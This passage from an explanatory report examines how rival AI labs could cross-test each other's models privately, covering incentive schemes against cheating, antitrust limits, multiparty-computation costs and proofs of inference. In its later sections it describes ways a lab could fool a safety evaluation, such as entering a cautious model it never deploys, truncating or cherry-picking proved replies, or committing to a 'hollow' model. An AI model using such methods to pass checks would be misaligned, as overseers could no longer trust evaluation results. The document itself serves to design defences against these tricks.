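Lab C sees the other two pieces before it has to publish its own. If learning the answer alone is worth $U^+$ and sharing it is worth $U$, lab C has no reason to quit as long as its deposit, $2q$, is greater than $U^+ - U$. Deterring collusion requires a larger deposit. If labs B and C pool their pieces after lab A has published, they learn the answer and together lose only $q$, so $q$ must exceed their joint gain from keeping the answer to themselves. If that gain is 10 million dollars, lab C must deposit more than 20 million. An honest lab gets its full deposit back unless its server crashes when it is due to publish.

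When labs post deposits, a stronger temptation to cheat requires larger deposits, whereas the coin protocols required many more attempts. The number of rounds grows only with the number of labs. Deposits can also deter a lab from suppressing an embarrassing answer after seeing it, but a lab that expects such an answer can still refuse to take part.

Somebody also has to hold the money. Bentov and Kumaresan designed their protocol for Bitcoin, a digital currency whose users jointly maintain the record of payments, but they note that PayPal or a trusted bank would also work. With Bitcoin, the labs have to trust that nobody controls most of the network's computing power. The pieces of the answer would also be public, so the labs would need to mask the answer with a key that only they know. A bank is simpler for three large companies. It is also a trusted third party, but it handles only money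 and pieces of an answer.

### Fines when detection is uncertain

A lab can also stay to the end and send false messages. Protocols that rule this out completely are inefficient, so *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) proposes catching the cheating lab with a known probability, called the deterrence factor. The paper starts from Yao's method for two parties, in which lab A encrypts a circuit so that lab B can run it without seeing the intermediate values. Lab A could cheat by encrypting a different circuit, such as one that leaks lab B's input.

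In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, lab A must prepare two encrypted copies of the computation. Lab B picks one at random, has lab A open it for checking, and runs the other. If one copy is false, lab B catches it half the time. With ten copies, of which lab B checks nine, the probability rises to 90%. Using two copies, the minimum, takes only about twice the work of a protocol for semi-honest parties. But *Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* warns that an honest party that runs a false copy could lose all the privacy of its input and get a wrong answer.

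Suppose undetected cheating is worth $G$, the other labs detect it with probability $p$, and a lab they catch gains nothing and pays a fine $F$. Cheating then has an expected payoff of $(1-p)G - pF$, so the fine deters it if

$$pF > (1-p)G.$$

A lab may also keep what it gained after the others catch it, for example if it has already read a rival's secret prompts. The condition is then $pF > G$. For a gain of 50 million dollars, the fine has to exceed these amounts:

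| Probability of detection | If a caught lab gains nothing | If it keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 million | 500 million |
| 50% | 50 million | 100 million |
| 90% | 5.6 million | 55.6 million |
| 99% | 0.5 million | 50.5 million |

A fine of $450 million is comparable to the cost of developing a leading model. Labs may not agree to risk that much when a software error could look like cheating, and the threat would do little to deter a lab that couldn't pay.

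A fine also requires evidence that convinces an outsider. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, lab B knows that lab A cheated but can't prove it to anyone else. In *Calling Out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi (2012) added a certificate of cheating that the honest party can publish or show to a judge. *Covert Security with Public Verifiability* suggests that the parties could sign a contract in advance that sets the penalty for proven cheating.

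The judge's work must also be small enough to be practical. In earlier schemes the judge had to recompute the whole protocol, which would take a great deal of computation if the labs had tested a large language model. *Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2022) reduces this to a single message. Each party signs commitments to its internal state as it works, so an honest party can point to the faulty step and the judge recomputes only that. The judge collects deposits beforehand and destroys the cheat's. A cheat can't escape by quitting when it learns that the others will catch it, because it has already left the evidence. *Insured MPC* (2020) guarantees that the parties either all receive the output or obtain public proof of who misbehaved.

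Faust and colleagues wanted financial penalties because an anonymous party on the internet can cheat and come back under a new name. A leading AI lab can't do that, so a published certificate of its cheating would hurt it even without a deposit. Courts are a less certain remedy, because US courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum far out of proportion to the expected loss. A fine of $450 million for $50 million of harm might well fail that test. Protocols that catch cheating most of the time can deter it with smaller fines, so labs have a legal as well as a financial reason to prefer them.

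### Deviations that leave no trace

If $p$ is zero, no fine is large enough. Several of the most tempting deviations are of this kind.

| What a lab does | What the other labs notice during the protocol |
|---|---|
| Quits after learning the answer | A missing message |
| Sends a false message | The cheating, with the probability built into the protocol |
| Pools its pieces with another lab to uncover a third lab's secret | Nothing |
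| Enters a false result | Nothing |
| Runs ten private tests and enters the best result | Nothing |
| Later deploys a different model | Nothing |

In the example of adding three secrets, labs B and C can work out lab A's figure by sharing what they know over the phone. Neither has sent a wrong message, so a certificate can't prove they cheated. The labs would have to rely on an employee to report the collusion, or choose a protocol that more labs would have to collude to break.

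The labs could create some chance of detecting false results by letting an auditor inspect a random tenth of all results. If a lab gained 50 million dollars from a false result, the fine would again have to exceed 450 million. The audits would also bring back a mediator, who would work less often but would still need access to a secret model at each inspection.

Another way to expose a false result is to have several parties compute it. *Delegate* (Biçer and Küpçü, 2026) considers a customer who gives the same job to several contractors and expects the same output from each. Earlier schemes made honest work the only Nash equilibrium, but they covered just two contractors or had no security proof against contractors who fully collaborate. *Delegate* has such a proof and uses commitments to stop contractors from copying each other's answers. Labs could use a scheme like this to check a score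 if several contractors could run the same model on the same test, but it wouldn't help if lab A gave all of them the wrong model.

Fines don't deter intruders either. *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) models intrusion as a game between a protocol designer, who first chooses a protocol, and an outside attacker, who then picks its best attack. The attacker gains from learning secrets or falsifying results, and pays a cost for each party it takes over. Suppose an attacker values lab A's figure at 30 million dollars and breaking into a lab costs 20 million. Breaking into labs B and C to reconstruct the figure from their pieces would cost 40 million, more than the figure is worth to the attacker. Breaking into lab A directly would still be profitable, and no protocol can prevent that.

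Garay and colleagues proved that every function has a protocol that is secure against an attacker who picks its targets in advance, if taking over parties costs enough compared with what the attacker gains by violating privacy. If the cost is too low, some functions have no secure protocol, but the designer can still choose the protocol that leaves the attacker with the smallest profit. Most of these results require only rough bounds on the attacker's gains. Labs can raise the cost of an attack by spending more on ordinary computer security.

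### Losing later exchanges

Labs that expect to deal with each other again can punish a cheat without a fine, by leaving it out next time. Let $\delta$ be the value today of one unit of payoff from the next exchange. It is below 1 because labs are impatient and because the next exchange may never happen. A lab that always cooperates gets $U$ each time, worth $U/(1-\delta)$ in total. A lab that cheats gets $U^+$ once and $U^-$ from then on. If the others always notice, cooperation pays when

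$$\frac{U}{1-\delta} \geq U^+ + \frac{\delta\, U^-}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \delta \geq \frac{U^+-U}{U^+-U^-}.$$

With the earlier payoffs of 10, 1 and 0, $\delta$ must be at least 0.9. A perfectly patient lab must therefore expect at least ten exchanges on average, including the current one.

A race to build more capable AI makes this condition harder to satisfy. Suppose the labs compare results every quarter, and each quarter there is a 15% chance that one of them gains a lead the others can't close, after which it has no reason to share. Even a perfectly patient lab has a $\delta$ of 0.85 and would rather cheat now. If the stolen knowledge could itself produce the decisive lead, the temptation is larger, and being excluded afterwards hardly matters to the winner. If the labs know when the race will end, the backward induction that rules out fixed-length protocols also applies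 to the whole series of exchanges.

Exclusion also depends on detection. If the others notice cheating only with probability $p$ and exclusion is worth 0, cooperation pays when

$$U^+ \leq U\cdot\frac{1-(1-p)\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.95$ and $U=1$, exclusion deters a lab whose gain from cheating is up to 20 if the others always notice, but only up to 2.9 if they notice one time in ten. Exclusion also harms the labs that impose it, since they no longer learn anything about the excluded lab's models.

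### What competition law allows

Labs that agree to exclude a cheat are competitors agreeing not to deal with another competitor. US courts condemn some agreements of this kind outright and judge others by their overall effect on competition (the "rule of reason"). In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to condemn outright a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed. Expulsion from a group of AI labs would hurt most if customers or regulators insisted on seeing the group's results, but the group would then control something its rivals need, and a court could condemn the expulsion outright.

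The rules on sharing information are unsettled. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had included "safety zones" (DLA Piper, 2026). The Justice Department (2026) invited comments on a replacement until April, and the agencies were still working on one in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). The department's acting antitrust head said that collaborations which help competition are "not only permissible but also encouraged" (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026), but the department had just intervened in two cases involving a third-party benchmarking service, one of them about turkey producers.

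A benchmarking service is a mediator, and replacing it with MPC would reduce what competitors learn about each other. That should help their legal defense, but they would still be exchanging information. A yes-or-no answer about safety is easier to defend than detailed results that reveal when a rival will release its next model. Companies are already cautious about sharing information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully share even about attempts to copy their models, according to a Bloomberg report that the International Center for Law & Economics cites.

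Under antitrust law, an agreement to delay any model that fails a test is riskier than an exchange of results. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Most of the experts on that panel opposed a formal exemption for AI companies, but many wanted guidance, such as Justice Department letters responding to specific proposals. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (September 2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development.

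Legal experts disagree about whether Congress should change antitrust law for AI companies that collaborate. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests.

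Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It exempts agreements that bring benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. Labs could try to justify a narrow safety exchange on those grounds, but regulators may not accept the argument. The EU's antitrust chief argued in September 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. At the same time, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them.

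Labs have more freedom when they act alone. A lab can usually publish a valid certificate of cheating, or decline to join the next exchange, without its rivals' agreement.

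## Measured cost of running a safety test under multiparty computation

Fines and exclusion can hold labs to a protocol only if the labs can afford to run it. Engineers have measured how much time and money MPC takes on real models, in one case for a test that closely resembles the cross-test question. Microsoft's *EzPC* describes how Stanford researchers tested their model, which predicts lung diseases from chest X-rays, on 500 images that belonged to a medical imaging centre. Neither side saw the other's data. Each image took 15 minutes, about 3,000 times as long as without MPC, and the whole test took five days and cost less than $100.

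That model had 7 million weights. A small language model has 7 billion, and it has to run once for every token (a word or part of a word) in its answer.

### Multiplying two secrets

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying weights by numbers that represent the text and adding the results. The usual way to multiply two secret-shared values uses a multiplication triple, which is two random secret numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. The labs hold pieces of all three before the test begins.

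Suppose lab A's model has a weight $w = 7$ and lab B's prompt contains the value $x = 9$. The labs work modulo 101, as in the example of adding three secrets.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 50 | 58 | 7 |
| Prompt value $x$ | 30 | 80 | 9 |
| $a$ | 90 | 14 | 3 |
| $b$ | 15 | 90 | 4 |
| $c = ab$ | 70 | 43 | 12 |

1. Each lab subtracts its piece of $a$ from its piece of $w$ and announces the result. Lab A announces 61 and lab B announces 44, which add up to 4. Both now know that $w - a = 4$.
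2. They do the same with $x$ and $b$. Lab A announces 15 and lab B announces 91, so $x - b = 5$.
3. The product is therefore $(4+a)(5+b) = 20 + 4b + 5a + c$. Each lab works out $4b + 5a + c$ from its own pieces, and lab A adds the 20. Lab A ends up with 95 and lab B with 69. These are pieces of 63, which is 7 × 9.

Anyone who doesn't know $a$ can't learn anything about the weight from the announced 4. The labs can use each triple only once, because if they used the same $a$ for a second weight, anyone could subtract one announcement from the other to get the difference between the weights. For a whole layer of the model, the labs use random matrices instead of single numbers and make all the announcements in one round.

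According to *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), the triples can come from a trusted dealer or from a preparatory protocol among the parties. A dealer never receives the model or the prompts, but one who knows that $a$ was 3 and learns from either lab that the announcement was 4 can work out that the weight is 7. Labs that use a dealer therefore still rely on a mediator, though one with a smaller role.

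### Softmax, activations and normalisation

On ordinary hardware, matrix multiplication accounts for most of the work of running a language model. MPC reverses this, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), an audit of 62 systems. Most of the work under MPC comes from three kinds of step between the multiplications. Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions, which requires finding the largest score, computing exponentials and dividing. Activation functions let large positive numbers through and suppress negative ones. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers, which requires an inverse square root.

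Labs can only add and multiply pieces, so they approximate these curves with polynomials or look-up tables. They also have to compare secret numbers to choose the right section of the curve without learning which one they chose. Neither lab can tell from its own piece whether a value is positive. For example, suppose numbers above 50 stand for negative ones, so that 94 means −7. When lab A holds 60, the value is 3 if lab B holds 44 and −7 if lab B holds 34.

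*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-party system with efficient comparisons, but each one still takes 18 rounds of messages. The labs need nine comparisons in a row to find the largest of 512 scores.

Several recent systems avoid most of these messages with function secret sharing, which splits a function into pieces instead of a value. The labs reveal the input with a random mask added, and each then evaluates its piece of the function alone. The drawback is that the labs need a very large set of keys, which they can use only once. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improved on Sigma, an earlier system of this kind. On BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, the steps it targeted took up 56% of Sigma's running time and 42% of FuseFSS's. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* reports a softmax made more than five times faster by narrowing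 the range of inputs the protocol has to handle.

The approximations also slightly change the model that the labs test. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on standard language tasks changed by less than 0.6 percentage points, which matters only if a failure count is close to the limit. Some designers go further and replace softmax with a simpler function, then retrain the model to recover its accuracy. The labs would learn little about the original model from a safety test of the retrained one.

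### What the fastest systems achieve

The largest model researchers had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. Das and colleagues found no larger model by July 2026, except in systems that encrypt only part of the model or leave most of its weights unused at any one time. The review *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that most evaluations still use nothing larger than BERT-sized models.

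The table gives figures for four systems from 2025 and 2026. BumbleBee and NEXUS use homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. BumbleBee combines it with secret sharing.

| System | Weights | Parties | Security | Hardware and network | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS | 8 billion | 2 and a dealer | Semi-honest | One graphics processor each, very fast link | 10.6 s per pass over 64 tokens | 160 GB of keys, plus messages |
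| BumbleBee | 7 billion | 2 | Semi-honest | Ordinary processors | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token |
| NEXUS | 7–13 billion | 2 | Semi-honest | Four graphics processors; hardly depends on the network | 52 s per token in batches of 32, about 1,700 s alone | Little |
| Mosformer | A small transformer | 3 | Malicious, if only one cheats | 16-core processors, 1 Gbit/s | 18 s per run | 1.5 GB per run |

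These figures are not a ranking of the systems. Das and colleagues compared 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair that had been measured under matching assumptions. FuseFSS, for example, treats the weights as public by default, and hiding them would add overhead. Reported times for the same system also differ. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about 8 minutes per token for BumbleBee, while Das and colleagues report nearly 14.

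*PermLLM* (2024) reported a much faster time, about 3 seconds per token for a model with 6 billion weights, but it doesn't belong in the table because it shuffles intermediate values instead of fully hiding them. Ritual's *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models* describes an attack that undoes this kind of shuffling almost perfectly within minutes. Das and colleagues also cite a 2026 attack that recovers weights.

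Rival labs would run the protocol between sites, where delays matter more than in a single data centre. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) reports tests of BERT-base with a system that uses triples. One text took 8 seconds on a local network and about three minutes over a link with the same bandwidth but a 70-millisecond round-trip delay. In batches of 128 texts, the delay added only about a third to the time per text, because all 128 shared the same rounds. Safety tests suit batching because lab B has every prompt ready at the start.

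### The cost of a thousand prompts

Suppose lab A's model has about 7 billion weights and must answer 1,000 of lab B's prompts with 500 tokens each, or 500,000 tokens in total. Assume each party's machine costs $0.001 per second and data transfer costs $0.02 per gigabyte, the cloud prices that Huang and colleagues used. The estimate below assumes that every token costs the same and, for three labs, relies on PUMA, a system from 2023.

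| | Two labs (BumbleBee) | Three labs (PUMA) | Two labs and a dealer (FuseFSS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per token | 832 s | 164 s | 10.6 s |
| Data per token | 5.6 GB | 2.1 GB | 160 GB |
| Time, one prompt after another | 13 years | 2.6 years | 2 months |
| Total data | 2,800 TB | 1,050 TB | 80,000 TB |
| Cost of machines | $832,000 | $246,000 | $11,000 |
| Cost of data transfer | $56,000 | $21,000 | $1,600,000 |

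If the labs rented enough machines to run all 1,000 prompts at once, BumbleBee would finish in about five days and PUMA in about one. FuseFSS would gain less, because sending its keys alone would take more than two weeks over a link of 50 gigabytes per second.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They are probably too low for long answers, because each pass takes more time and data as the text gets longer. When Ma and colleagues lengthened the input to BERT-base from 32 to 512 tokens, the time rose from 0.5 to 5.3 seconds and the data from 0.2 to 6.3 gigabytes. But BumbleBee's figure comes from ordinary processors, and graphics processors might reduce it considerably.

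The labs could also reduce the cost by making each prompt a multiple-choice question. The model then has to produce only one token per prompt, and the BumbleBee estimate drops to less than $2,000 plus the cost of reading longer prompts. By comparison, a secure enclave adds less than 7% to the cost of ordinary computing, according to benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

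### Frontier models and agents

For a model with 405 billion weights, Das and colleagues project that each token would take 2.6 hours and 119 gigabytes of communication with PUMA's three-party method, or 13 hours and 43 gigabytes with BumbleBee's two-party method. At the same prices, 500,000 tokens would cost about $15 million with three labs and $47 million with two. Even if every prompt ran at once, the test would take nearly two months with three labs and nine months with two. A leading lab could pay this, but it is unlikely to delay a release for nine months to get one score.

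The projection is for a model 31 times the size of the largest one measured, and Das and colleagues warn that it can't account for obstacles such as running out of memory. They trust only the rough conclusion that private computation is a thousand to a hundred thousand times slower than ordinary computation. The largest models have more than a trillion weights. Some are divided into "experts", only a few of which process each token, so the computation they need might grow more slowly than their size. But the choice of experts depends on the prompt, so the labs must hide it too. *SecMoE* (2026) makes that choice secretly, using communication that grows almost in proportion to the number of experts.

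Agent tests, in which a model works through a long task by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next, are harder still. The model has to produce its tokens in order, so extra machines don't help. If one task takes 100,000 tokens, a model of 7 billion weights would need about six months to complete it with PUMA. A website or test computer also has to receive the model's commands in readable form, so whoever operates these tools sees much of what the model does.

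MPC is more practical for the smaller models that labs use as safeguards, such as a filter that flags dangerous requests. Running 1,000 short texts through a filter the size of BERT-base would take about two hours at the rate Huang and colleagues measured between distant sites, though it could take longer if the filter's weights also had to stay secret.

### Three numbers instead of a model

The comparison question requires very little data or time. Three labs each enter a failure count, compare it with the limit and combine the three results. In Cheng and colleagues' measurements, a comparison used about 120 bytes. Three simultaneous comparisons would therefore use less than half a kilobyte, and 18 rounds at 70 milliseconds each would take about 1.3 seconds. Preparing the keys and combining the results would add a little more.

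Repeating the release of the score to hide the last round also takes little time compared with a model run that lasts days. The coin protocol's 625 rounds would take about 44 seconds over the same connection. If each of the 17 iterations in Gordon and Katz's protocol took 20 rounds, the protocol would take about 24 seconds.

Self-interest also increases the resources the test needs. The incentive protocols assume that the labs have computed the score correctly, and a semi-honest system can't guarantee that. Lab A could alter the right values near the end of the computation to make its model appear to refuse a dangerous request. If labs want a higher score, the test therefore needs a system with malicious security, or at least a good chance of catching such changes. Of the 62 systems in Das and colleagues' audit, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four withstand malicious ones.

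The overhead of this protection is falling. On BERT and GPT-2, Mosformer matched or beat several semi-honest systems in the main phase of the computation, though it assumes that at most one of its three parties cheats.

### Who could rebuild the weights

PUMA and Mosformer are honest-majority schemes, which are fast partly because each party holds more than one piece of every value. Suppose the labs split a weight of 7 from lab A's model into 50, 30 and 28, which add up to 108, or 7 modulo 101. Lab A holds 50 and 30, lab B holds 30 and 28, and lab C holds 28 and 50. No lab can work out the weight from its own two pieces, but any two labs hold all three pieces between them. If labs B and C pool their pieces of every weight, they have a complete copy of lab A's model.

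Lab A wouldn't notice if the other two labs combined their pieces, and they could also wait to do it. If both kept their pieces, one lab might buy the other years later, or a thief might break into both. Lab A would be risking its most valuable secret on the assumption that two rivals never cooperate against it.

Adding parties makes collusion harder but slows the computation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), increasing the number of parties from two to five raised the time to run small neural networks from under a second to several seconds, excluding network delays. Li, Hao and Chen (2026) note in *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings* that the standard form of secret sharing for larger groups requires a lot of communication.

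A simpler solution is to leave lab C out, since the cross-test question concerns only labs A and B. In a two-party protocol without a dealer, nobody can rebuild the weights without lab A's pieces. Based on the figures above, the two-party protocol takes about five times as long per token as the three-party version.

Three or more labs can use a dishonest-majority protocol, which keeps lab A's weights secret even if all the others collude. Li and Song (2026) compare the costs for a widely used family of these protocols. The best semi-honest version sends $4n$ numbers per multiplication among $n$ parties, while earlier maliciously secure versions sent at least $10n$ or required an additional kind of encryption. For three labs, $4n$ is 12 numbers and $10n$ is 30. Li and Song's maliciously secure version also sends $4n$. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a maliciously secure system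 for language models whose communication grows in proportion to the number of parties. It ran up to 18.9 times faster than earlier frameworks.

None of the four systems in the first table gives the labs everything they would want for a cross-test. FuseFSS needs a dealer, BumbleBee and NEXUS assume the parties follow instructions, and Mosformer would let two labs rebuild the third lab's weights. A system without these weaknesses would probably cost more than the estimates above.

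### Problems that must stay hard

Plain secret sharing is secure against unlimited computing power as long as the colluding parties are too few to reconstruct the secret. The protocols that protect lab A from collusion depend more heavily on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Homomorphic encryption usually relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Compact methods for generating triples, like the one that Li and Song's comparison assumes, typically rely on the difficulty of solving a large system of linear equations when some of them are wrong. The keys for function secret sharing rely on pseudorandom number generators, which are often built from standard ciphers.

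Huang and colleagues set their homomorphic encryption to 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attack should take about $2^{128}$ steps. A person or an AI system could find a better attack. Larger encryption keys might protect future tests, but they wouldn't protect messages already recorded. They would also require more computation. The risk to model weights fades as the model becomes obsolete, but hazardous test prompts may have to stay secret for much longer.

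### What the outputs reveal

Even a perfect protocol reveals its output. A failure count between 0 and 1,000 contains at most 10 bits of information, so a thousand tests would reveal about a kilobyte. The weights of a small language model take up roughly 14 gigabytes, so Lab B can't reconstruct the model from scores alone. But comparing the scores of nearly identical tests can expose individual answers, so the labs should agree in advance on how many tests to run.

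More detailed outputs are riskier. To choose each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and its last layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can use linear algebra to find the length of that list and recover much of the last layer. The protocol should keep these scores hidden.

Someone also has to decide which answers count as failures. If lab B reads the answers, it gets a preview of an unreleased model and half a million tokens it could use to train its own model. The labs could instead have a second model grade the answers inside the protocol, but a grader as large as the first model could double the cost or more.

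Other information leaks while the protocol runs. Das and colleagues note that private systems usually reveal the model's architecture, which developers often consider a trade secret, and that many also reveal the number of tokens. Since a refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer, the lengths could show which prompts the model refused. The labs can prevent this by running every answer to 500 tokens, but then each refusal takes as much computation as a full answer.

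## Proving that the tested model is the real one

Even if the MPC runs flawlessly, lab A can enter a cautious model that it never sells. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives its users a biased one. Lab A therefore has to prove that the model it enters in the test and the model it serves to users have the same weights.

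1. Before the test, lab A publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. It proves that the replies in the test came from the committed weights.
3. While the model is in service, it proves that customers' replies come from those weights too.

In 2024, researchers demonstrated how to combine proofs of a model's benchmark scores with later challenges to check that the model in use has the tested weights.

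Lab A should commit to the tested model before it sees lab B's prompts, so that it can't tune the model to them. The commitment should also cover whatever else shapes the replies, such as filters and the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. The commitment in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes these hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each token.

A commitment doesn't show that the weights are those of the advertised model. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), a verifier accepts any reply produced by weights that match the commitment, so a provider could commit to a "hollow" model that takes almost no real computation to run. This is a serious gap for a customer who was promised a particular model, but it matters less to lab B if one commitment covers both the test and the service, because lab A would then have to sell the hollow model.

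### How a proof of inference works

Inference means running a trained model. A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets lab B check a reply without seeing the weights or repeating the computation. It relies on the fact that checking a large calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose lab A claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\44&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

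The 44 should be 43. Lab B picks two random numbers, say 10 and 3, writes them as a column, and multiplies both sides by it, working modulo 101. On the left, it multiplies the column by the second matrix and the result by the first, which gives 54 and 75. On the right it gets 54 and 85, so the claim is false. The error would have gone undetected only if the first random number had been 0, which has a chance of 1 in 101. For large matrices, this check is far quicker than redoing the multiplication. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws the random numbers from about $2^{124}$ possibilities, so an error has practically no chance of going undetected.

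In a full proof, lab A commits to every intermediate number in the computation. The random numbers used to check the computation come from a hash of these commitments, so lab A can't choose its errors to fit them. The proof checks steps like softmax against fixed tables of permitted inputs and outputs. To keep the weights secret, lab A also has to mask the values it reveals.

The proof must also rule out numbers that wrap around. Modulo 101, 7 × 15 equals 4, so lab A could pass off 4 as the product. Solberg proves limits on the size of the numbers at every step to prevent this.

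These proofs deal with whole numbers, but labs normally run their models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can depend on the hardware and the order of the additions. Lab A therefore has to convert its model into an integer version. With FlashProve, a system that Anthropic released in November 2026, the converted model's most likely token differs from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, according to Solberg. For Sable, the figure is 13.7%. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge. This suggests that the conversion did little harm to their competence, but the labs would have to check separately whether it changes how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

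### From hours to seconds

As recently as 2025, these proofs were too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. On ordinary processors, the proofs are still slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 with a 16-token input.

Graphics processors and better protocols have changed this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds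 on one graphics processor when it handles requests in batches.

The table compares it with Sable and with zkLLM, an earlier system that Anchuri and colleagues timed on their own hardware.

| System | Weights | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s per run | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
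| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s per 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model, that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, and that proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it.

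FlashProve would need 42 batches for a cross-test of 1,000 prompts, if each prompt fits in one 1,024-token request. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports about 224 seconds per batch, so the proofs would take 2.6 hours. At the machine price used for the MPC estimates, they would cost less than $10, compared with $832,000 for a two-party MPC test of a much smaller model.

The proof takes much less computation than MPC because lab A runs its own model on its own machines and can see the whole computation. That includes every prompt, so lab B could use each prompt only once and would have to leave out those too hazardous to share. Proofs of inference can replace MPC in a cross-test only if lab B is willing to reveal its test to lab A.

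What a proof covers matters more for a safety test than for an ordinary customer. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the most likely one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that lab A has cut short. Lab A could therefore stop a harmful answer after a harmless first sentence, or generate ten replies to the same prompt and prove the safest. Solberg closes both gaps by proving where the reply ends and fixing the random choices with a number that the client helps to set. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights.

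Lab B also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A fault in the checking program could cause it to accept a false proof, and a fault in the proving program could leak lab A's weights.

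### Checking what customers receive

Lab A could keep a record of the replies it sells and prove a random one in 10,000 when challenged, instead of proving every reply. Even if each proof took 94 times as much computation as the original reply, this would add less than 1% to the lab's total computation. If lab A served another model for 1% of its replies, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of detecting it. FlashProve's commitment lasts for about 16 million requests, which would cover 160 billion replies if only one in 10,000 were proved.

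Lab A must record each reply before learning whether it will have to prove that the tested model produced that reply, and the labs must treat a missing proof as a failed one. The checks must also cover all customers, because if only lab B asked for proofs, lab A could recognise lab B's account and provide the tested model only to that account.

Labs have their own reason to adopt such a system, which makes it easier to agree on than a burdensome inspection. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May workshop on verifying AI development, notes that proofs of inference would also help developers detect insiders or intruders who tamper with a deployed model.

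Song objects that FlashProve proves an integer version of the model rather than the one customers use. Native arithmetic sometimes gives a different token from the integer version, and then an honest provider can't produce a proof. Song's alternative leaves the service unchanged and proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding errors in each one. In one setting, the method took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

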